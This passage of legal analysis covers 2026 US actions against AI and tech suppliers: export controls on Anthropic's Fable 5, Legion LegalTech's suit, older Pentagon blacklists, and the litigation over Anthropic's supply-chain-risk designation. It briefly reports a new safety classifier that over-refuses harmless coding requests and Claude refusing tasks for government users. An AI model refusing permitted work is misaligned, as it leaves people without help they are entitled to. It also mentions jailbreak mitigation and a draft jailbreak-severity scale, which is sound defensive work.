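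Under ordinary principles, a challenger should win the argument about release, at least for customers who only receive answers, but it might still lose in court. Because of the APA exemption, a challenger without a good constitutional claim must show that Commerce broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. No statute expressly states that answering a prompt isn't an export. The clearest statements to that effect come from Commerce, and the government would argue that Commerce is free to change its position.

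### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic didn't sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada.

Legion's Canadian developers were among the people the order barred, which made Legion a better plaintiff than most customers. Someone who sues over an order addressed to another company has to show that the order caused the harm. If an American customer with only American staff had sued, the government could have replied that Lutnick had not barred Americans and that Anthropic had chosen to switch everyone off, though the customer could have answered that Anthropic had no practical choice. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5,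 according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

Legion argued that Commerce had violated the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, and it invoked the major questions doctrine. The APA claim had to overcome the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from APA review. The IEEPA claim made some sense because section 4817 borrows IEEPA's exceptions.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind can't catch up while AI is moving so fast. Legion probably chose the word "existential" with the D.C. Circuit's traditional test of irreparable harm in mind.

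The case lasted only a few weeks. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the suit once its developers had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on its arguments. Legion might have tried to continue, because Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back, and the judge in the Tornado Cash case had refused to let the Treasury end that suit by withdrawing its sanction. But Legion was a small company and had little reason to pay for a test case once it had its tools back.

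### Voluntary vetting in practice

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It invites developers to show the government certain powerful models before release, for a security review of up to 30 days. According to the R Street Institute, Trump abandoned an earlier plan that allowed 90 days after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. It gave officials 60 days, until early August, to develop a classified way of testing which models count as "covered frontier models".

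The R Street Institute called the Fable letter the pre-clearance regime that Trump had disclaimed. Legally, the letter and the disclaimer can coexist, because the disclaimer limits only what the June order creates, not the older export powers. In practice, the letter made the voluntary review harder to decline, because developers now knew that Commerce could take a model off the market on a Friday evening. The law firm HSF Kramer reached the same conclusion about the risk of not taking part.

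OpenAI was the first visible case. In late June it previewed GPT-5.6 to the government. At officials' request, which was apparently enough on its own, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and, Axios reports, called the government's reviews unsustainable.

Anthropic got its models back partly by agreeing to cooperate with the government. As Spencer Fane describes it, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The letter contains no test for when that would happen and gives Anthropic no right to a warning or an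 appeal.

Anthropic published its own, more specific list. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce's testing office examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, even though Lutnick had shut down the version with the old ones.

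Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others could discover them. Officials had no agreed standard of this kind in June. If they adopted something like it, they would have to compare a suspect model with its rivals before acting.

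When the models became available again, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Approving a product is a licensing office's job, but the June order had ruled out licensing.

### The November rule on remote access

In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models. No later letter of this kind seems to have become public by early December 2026, but Commerce doesn't publish these letters, and a company that received one might prefer not to disclose it.

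Commerce did issue a public rule on remote access in November, but it concerns computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop foreign firms from renting chips in a third country that they couldn't import. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

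Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The requirement applies to the chips, which someone actually ships or transfers, so Commerce didn't need to claim that using a computer from abroad is itself an export, the sort of claim Lutnick's June letter depended on.

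The November rule also deleted the control-list entry for AI model weights, which Commerce had kept but not enforced since May 2025. Developers therefore have no published threshold to check a new model against. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested that Commerce set one by defining the worrying abilities in technical terms and putting them in the holding category it used in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. Companies would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

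## Government blacklists of technology suppliers before 2026: Kaspersky, Xiaomi and Luokung

Export controls stop a company from supplying its customers, whereas a blacklist warns customers against buying from it. Officials publicly name a supplier as a security risk and bar part of the government from buying its products, but other customers can decide for themselves. Between 2017 and 2021, two agencies blacklisted technology companies using powers they had never used that way. The Department of Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Pentagon applied a law it had ignored for two decades to Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, and Luokung, a Chinese mapping and location-data company. Neither power came from the supply-chain statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026.

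### What a listing does to a company

Lost government sales can be the smallest part of the damage to a blacklisted supplier. Federal agencies' Kaspersky licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual American sales.

A blacklist that restricts investors can cost a company far more. When the Pentagon blacklisted Xiaomi in January 2021, an executive order already barred Americans from buying blacklisted companies' shares and gave them a year to sell any they held. Xiaomi's share price fell 9.5% in about a month, erasing about $10 billion of market value, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The order covered only securities, so people could still buy Xiaomi phones, but a major European customer backed out of a planned partnership and two other large customers said they would have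 to focus on other brands.

The clearest example of customers leaving a supplier before any law required it is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does laboratory work and manufacturing for drug companies and earns about 70% of its revenue from American customers. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026. No law forbade drug companies from using WuXi, though a new statute, the BIOSECURE Act, may eventually stop federal contractors from using some listed biotechnology suppliers on government work. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to name the first of those suppliers. Within weeks of the Pentagon's listing, some customers had cancelled or paused projects, a supplier had suspended shipments, and law firms were advising drug companies to look elsewhere. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for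 the District of Columbia thought these customers were behaving sensibly, since many of them depend on federal money.

A company on the Pentagon's list can also lose its lobbyists. Fortune (2026) reports that Congress has barred the Pentagon from contracting with anyone whose lobbyists also represent a listed company, and that lobbyists dropped their Chinese clients on the list. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, sued after the Pentagon listed it in June 2026. Within two weeks it won temporary relief from the lobbying restriction only.

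Losses of this kind have helped listed companies get preliminary injunctions. Because a company can't recover damages from the government, Boasberg and the judge in Xiaomi's case required only a serious loss, not a threat to the company's survival. The government told Boasberg that WuXi's losses were trivial beside its annual revenue of $6.7 billion. He replied that a loss need not be a large share of revenue to count, and that WuXi's losses from the first weeks were still growing. The government also argued that customers would return once WuXi came off the list. Boasberg doubted it, because a drug company that has been through the slow process of approving a new laboratory is unlikely to repeat it.

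### Kaspersky and the ban from Congress

On 13 September 2017 Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke directed federal agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems and remove them. She relied on a 2014 law that lets the department give other agencies binding instructions about network security. Earlier instructions had covered things like fixing known software flaws, and none had banned a named company's products. An antivirus program has to read the files on a computer and can send some of them back to its maker. Duke's department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access, with or without Kaspersky's help.

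Kaspersky could object only after Duke had issued the directive, which the department confirmed that December. The company sued within days, arguing that it should have had a chance to respond first, according to SecurityWeek. By then President Trump had signed a defence bill banning Kaspersky products throughout the federal government from October 2018, a wider ban than Duke's.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed Kaspersky's suit against the directive because the statute would have kept the company out of the federal market even if she had struck the directive down. No court decided whether Duke had enough evidence or had to warn the company first.

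Kaspersky's other suit argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), stressing the government's need to "act swiftly against perceived threats" to its networks. The D.C. Circuit affirmed her decision in November 2018, according to Justia's summary of *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

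Congress had clearly singled out one company, so the appeal depended on whether the ban was punishment. To decide this, judges compare the measure with historical punishments such as banishment, ask whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and look for signs that Congress meant to punish. Judge David Tatel, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found that Congress was protecting federal computers. Kaspersky had lost the federal government as a customer but could sell to everyone else. It argued that Congress could have chosen something milder, but that would have mattered only if the burden was so disproportionate that the security purpose looked like a pretence.

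This reasoning is persuasive about the statute, but it barely addresses what happens when other customers copy the government. Kaspersky kept selling to American consumers until June 2024, when the Commerce Department barred it from the whole market. That was the first ban under Commerce's procedure for reviewing foreign technology, which rested on the emergency declared under IEEPA in 2019.

### A list that took two decades to appear

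Section 1237 of the defence act for fiscal year 1999, enacted in October 1998, required the Pentagon to publish a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States and to update it every year. Congress widened the definition in 2004 because it thought the law missed some companies helping to modernise China's military, but the Pentagon didn't publish its first list until 24 June 2020. That list named twenty companies, and the Pentagon added fifteen more by the end of the year.

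Being on the Pentagon's list had little practical effect until November 2020, when Trump used IEEPA to ban American investment in listed companies. The Pentagon added Xiaomi and Luokung on 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office.

Xiaomi sued two weeks later and learned the reasons only through the lawsuit. The Pentagon had written a two-page memorandum that cited two facts. Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G wireless technology and artificial intelligence, both of which have military uses, and a Chinese ministry had recognised its founder, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

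Judge Rudolph Contreras granted Xiaomi a preliminary injunction on 12 March 2021. He noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award as Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, including people who ran companies making infant formula and chili sauce. He reasoned that any phone maker that ignored 5G and AI would soon have obsolete products. If investing in these technologies were enough to justify a listing, the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese technology company, and perhaps American ones with Chinese subsidiaries. The Pentagon had also misquoted the statute as covering companies affiliated with China's defence industry, when it covered only those owned or controlled by an entity with that affiliation.

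The government conceded that neither the Chinese military nor a ministry owned or controlled Xiaomi, so its case depended on whether Xiaomi was "affiliated" with either. It cited dictionary definitions that required only a common purpose or close association. Contreras held that an affiliate is a company effectively controlled by another or under common ownership or control with others. The Pentagon's regulations defined the word similarly.

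Contreras also held the long disuse against the Pentagon when he weighed the public interest. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake in a process that officials had neglected for almost twenty years. Importers later used disuse differently in the IEEPA tariff case, arguing that it suggested the power didn't exist. Nobody doubted the Pentagon's power, because Congress had ordered it to make a list. The government could fairly say that China had changed since 1998 and that one administration's neglect shouldn't bind the next. But after ignoring an annual duty for that long, officials had a weak case that a few months' delay would be dangerous.

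Luokung won its injunction from the same judge on 5 May. He again thought the Pentagon's interpretation of affiliation too broad, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*. Luokung also complained that the Pentagon had misnamed it on the list and corrected the error only after the company sued (Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021)).

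The government then abandoned both listings. In May it agreed to remove Xiaomi, as the law firm Wiley explains in *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*. In June President Biden replaced Trump's investment ban with one that used a different list, run by the Treasury. Luokung wasn't on that list and dropped its suit.

### Section 1260H and the fuller files

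Congress had passed a replacement for the old law on 1 January 2021, two weeks before the Pentagon listed Xiaomi under the old one. The replacement, Section 1260H of that year's defence act, added "military-civil fusion contributors", companies that help China's defence industry and meet one of several tests. One test is whether a company knowingly receives Chinese government help through science programmes run by military planning agencies.

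The injunctions seem to have had more influence on the amendments of December 2024. Congress defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", close to the meaning Contreras had rejected. It also required the Pentagon to publish a reason for each listing, and let the government show classified evidence to a judge privately. Other laws attached penalties to the list, including a ban on new Pentagon contracts from 30 June 2026. By that summer the list had grown to 188 companies.

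The laser sensor maker Hesai sued in May 2024 over its first listing by the Pentagon. Government lawyers had concluded they could not win, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the trade newsletter WTTL. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and relisted Hesai the same day, with more grounds and more evidence. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025 and the listing of the drone maker DJI that September.

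The Pentagon's evidence against DJI was better than its evidence against Xiaomi, but it again included a state honour, DJI's recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article described tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan for such centres. The Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving some of these benefits, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted the inference. Under the new law, state assistance could itself help qualify a company for the list, so this honour mattered much more than Lei Jun's had. The court also rejected DJI's complaint that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same recognition and weren't on the list, because the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

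### The 2026 appeals

Both of Friedman's rulings had trouble on appeal. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Bradley Garcia reversed on one point. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, officials had blacked out everything except the heading of the section on how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. Friedman had relied instead on the government's arguments in court and facts from elsewhere in the report. On remand he may read the classified text, so the listing could still survive.

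DJI lost its claim that the Pentagon should have warned it before listing it, but Hesai won the same claim four days later in another opinion by Garcia. DJI had argued only that the stigma of being listed shut it out of its trade, which is hard to believe of a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai succeeded by pointing out that the law automatically disqualifies listed companies from certain government contracts. Other listed companies can now make the same argument.

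The Pentagon also weakened its own case when it tried to repair Hesai's listing. According to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025), Friedman had thought that letters Hesai sent in the spring of 2024 gave it a fair chance to respond. But those letters answered the first listing, and the second relied partly on new material, so Garcia could not assume that a reply to that material would have made no difference.

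### Whether later listings are better

These cases suggest a hypothesis that new ones can test. When officials first use a blacklist power against technology companies, judges will find the record too thin, and after losing, the agency will build stronger records that hold up in court. The evidence at the end of 2025 seemed to fit, since Xiaomi and Luokung had won and Hesai and DJI had later lost.

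WuXi's case had the opposite outcome on 7 August 2026, six years after the Pentagon published its first list. Boasberg found that the Pentagon had misread its own sources for each of its three reasons for listing the company.

Officials claimed that the Chinese state indirectly owned part of WuXi through a state-linked investment fund with a 5.32% stake. The sources they cited actually showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth more than 40 times everything the fund owned, and that the fund really held about 0.001%.

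The other two reasons concerned drug studies at hospitals linked to the Chinese military or to universities under a defence agency. The Pentagon described WuXi as a partner that had received government approval for the studies, but the approval records listed it only as a third-party laboratory. The records named the University of Michigan as the applicant for one study, a more central role, and Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company.

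WuXi briefed Pentagon officials in 2024 and again in November 2025. Between those meetings, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Congress that the company belonged on the list. The internal report that justified the listing is dated 29 May 2026, ten days before the Pentagon announced the listing and more than three months after officials briefly posted the same one-sentence reason online. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that officials chose the company first and assembled the case afterwards.

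Kaspersky doesn't fit the other half of the claim well, because the first use against it survived. Congress stepped in before any judge examined the department's evidence, so the case shows that a first use can survive despite a weak or untested record if Congress acts quickly enough, but not that this record was sound.

The sample is also small and far from random. Companies are more likely to sue when the evidence against them looks weak, so the government's losses probably make its typical listing look worse than it is. Even so, in the cases that reached court, the improvement came mainly from changes in the law. Congress widened the definitions, which made honours and loose associations count. The Pentagon handled the evidence better in DJI's case, then very badly in WuXi's.

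Losing in court also does the Pentagon little harm, because it can list a company again. It relisted Hesai and DJI in June 2026, giving new reasons for DJI. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed WuXi in November because of the injunction. The removal was "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026). A second WuXi listing would test the claim well, since Boasberg told the Pentagon what it had got wrong. Alibaba's suit, still pending in California, may test it sooner.

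## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi fought a list that Congress had written for Chinese companies. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated an American company, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk. He signed two letters that day, each under a separate procurement statute, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

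### The two statutes

Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 in its 2011 defence act because it feared attackers could reach military systems through a globalised IT industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the power described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the federal government.

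| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use |
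| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the types of purchasing action the agency may take |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The urgency exception in the 2018 law lets an agency head act before warning the supplier if "an urgent national security interest" requires it, but the agency head must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The military statute instead relies on safeguards within the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

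The military statute also lets the Secretary withhold his reasons, and if he does, a clause limits review by the courts. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, wrote that Anthropic had several arguments against applying that clause, including that it might limit review only of the decision to withhold information. The government eventually filed its whole record on the public docket.

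Neither court had much precedent to work from. In April the D.C. Circuit said it had found no ruling "shedding much light" on the questions the 2018 law raised.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

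In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

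At the 24 February meeting where he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, according to testimony the government did not dispute, never suggested that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. But he warned that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

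President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, except that the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a radical left company that had tried to strong-arm the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

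The written justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here".

Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also argued that AI models are opaque, so a new version could contain hidden flaws. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked the episode to Palantir, a defence software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the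 designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### The California case

Anthropic sued on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, challenging both posts and the designation under the military statute. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March in a 43-page ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She suspended all three measures but allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by any lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay and obeyed the injunction for five months. On 27 August, Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim.

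Her main ground was retaliation. The government may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

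Government lawyers argued that the case concerned a contract term and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed because the parties were negotiating how far a government should use powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern. She then considered motive. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the press reported the dispute. Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced the punishment, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's public statements among the reasons for distrusting it.

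Lin found further support in the government lawyers' statement that officials feared Anthropic would secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that the Pentagon would still have feared sabotage if Anthropic had signed, so the refusal to sign couldn't explain the designation. That inference is a little hasty, since the refusal may be what made officials doubt the company. The speed of the designation and the language of the posts are better evidence of motive.

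Judges use a more lenient test when the government acts as an employer or customer, weighing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin thought that test did not apply, because a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract, and said the government would have failed it anyway. At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and he would not answer yes or no.

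A plausible security reason can defeat a retaliation claim. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a federal employees' union's claim that an executive order was retaliatory. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and the court thought it rested on a legitimate security concern. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the orders themselves. Anthropic would have had a much harder case if Hegseth had posted nothing and Michael had written only about model updates.

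Lin also held that Anthropic had a due process right to a warning and a chance to reply before the designation. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's ruling for Hesai, issued nine days earlier. The designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work, which together were enough to trigger due process protection. The government showed no particular need for haste.

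A hearing would have been useful because Michael's main fear was unfounded. Once Anthropic delivers a model for use on military systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this and later stopped relying on Michael's claim.

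Lin read the military statute's definition of risk as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, so its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was distrust. Lin reasoned that the statute would barely limit a defence secretary who could designate any supplier he found difficult.

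Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was easier for Judge Lin to rule on. His lawyers admitted that no statute authorised it and asked her not to take his post announcing it at face value, but she read it literally.

The government also conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of milder measures, and he left the required explanation out of his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin disagreed that the errors were harmless because the missing steps were the main checks on the power.

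Lin found that the designation's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, drawing on the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason. Michael had prepared the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Lin also noted that officials had kept discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

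Lin also held that nine agencies had acted unlawfully by cutting off Anthropic. Eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, were following Trump's post, while the Pentagon was following Hegseth's post and the designation. That holding did not cover five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had taken only provisional steps.

Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on *Youngstown* to argue that neither the Constitution nor any statute let the President order every agency to drop a supplier. Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and hadn't sued under them. Lin followed a 1994 Supreme Court decision, *Dalton v. Specter*, under which a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic won on retaliation, so the loss mattered little, but it shows that *Youngstown* is hard to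 use without identifying a specific limit the President has crossed.

Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the posts. She refused to delay the injunction even for a week.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 statute to the D.C. Circuit, so Lin could not rule on the second designation. Anthropic challenged it there on the same day it sued in California. On 8 April, a panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend it.

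The panel accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm because it had no way to recover lost income from the government. But it treated the constitutional injuries as mostly financial, since Anthropic had not shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking, and it noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The judges also thought a stay would make the military keep relying, during a conflict, on a supplier it no longer wanted. They did not rule on the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult," and scheduled an early hearing.

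At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government had already begun to repair its procedure by sending Anthropic the material behind the designation on 19 March, and Anthropic replied. Hegseth refused to reverse his decision on 3 June, and the court combined Anthropic's challenge to that refusal with the original case.

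On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao. His central point was that the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" cover a supplier with no bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post, quotes the opinion at length, including his summary that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

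Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and has blocked tasks such as making biological weapons. Katsas reasoned that a company that builds a product to refuse certain requests is manipulating its design to deny the user a function. That reading made the argument about a kill switch less important. Even if Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, the company decides how the next version will behave, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

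Katsas also found evidence that the risk was real. Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of taking milder measures, and did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude.

The panel rejected Anthropic's procedural claims. It held that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless because the company had since replied to the full material and failed to persuade Hegseth. It also held that, given the need to act quickly, a hearing afterwards satisfied due process. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

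Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so required deception or an intent to subvert. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

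"Extract data" appears in the same list, and a company can extract data without malice, which supports Katsas's reading. But nearly every software company designs its products not to do certain things. A maker of drones that won't fly near airports denies its customers a function in the sense he describes. On his reading, the main protections left to such a company are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, and he let Hegseth make the second finding without studying how contractors used the product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

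### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. The military law uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest an enemy working in secret. The 2018 law drops "adversary" and replaces "subvert" with another word. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the military law's narrower definition.

The courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's contractor ban. Their breadth suggested punishment, because neither a tax office's chatbot nor a contractor's private accounts had much to do with military software. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain. By April the Pentagon was letting contractors use Claude in work for other customers, so the measure before Katsas was much narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post.

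The requested remedies also raised different concerns. Lin could reason that her order did not harm the military, since the Pentagon could still stop using Anthropic by ordinary means. The D.C. judges thought a stay would keep Claude inside military systems. That concern was probably overstated for the Pentagon's own contracts, which it could end or let expire. It was stronger for subcontracts, since a contractor may have built Claude into its own product. But Lin pointed out that this reason did not appear in Michael's memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors.

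Lin and Katsas drew opposite conclusions from some of the same events. Katsas counted Claude's refusals as evidence that it might fail a government user at a bad moment. The refusals included a 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, and Lin saw no sign that officials were dissatisfied. On updates, Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, while Katsas stressed that it must eventually install one.

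Neither the statutes nor the records fully explain the disagreement over speech. Michael's memorandum, which complained about hostile press, was important in both cases. Lin asked whether the Pentagon would have gone so far if Anthropic had refused quietly, and she put the burden of proof on the government. Katsas treated the refusal itself as the cause. His account is plausible for the decision to stop buying Claude, which even Lin thought the Pentagon could lawfully do, but less convincing for the decision to call the company a security risk.

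Katsas's statutory theory also fits awkwardly with his finding about motive. He traced the risk to how Anthropic trains Claude, but the clause Hegseth demanded would have changed the contract, not the training. According to the California record, the two disputed limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. So the training risk would have remained if Anthropic had signed, and the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept it in that case. The government could answer that a company that won't agree to lawful uses in a contract is more likely to train future versions against them.

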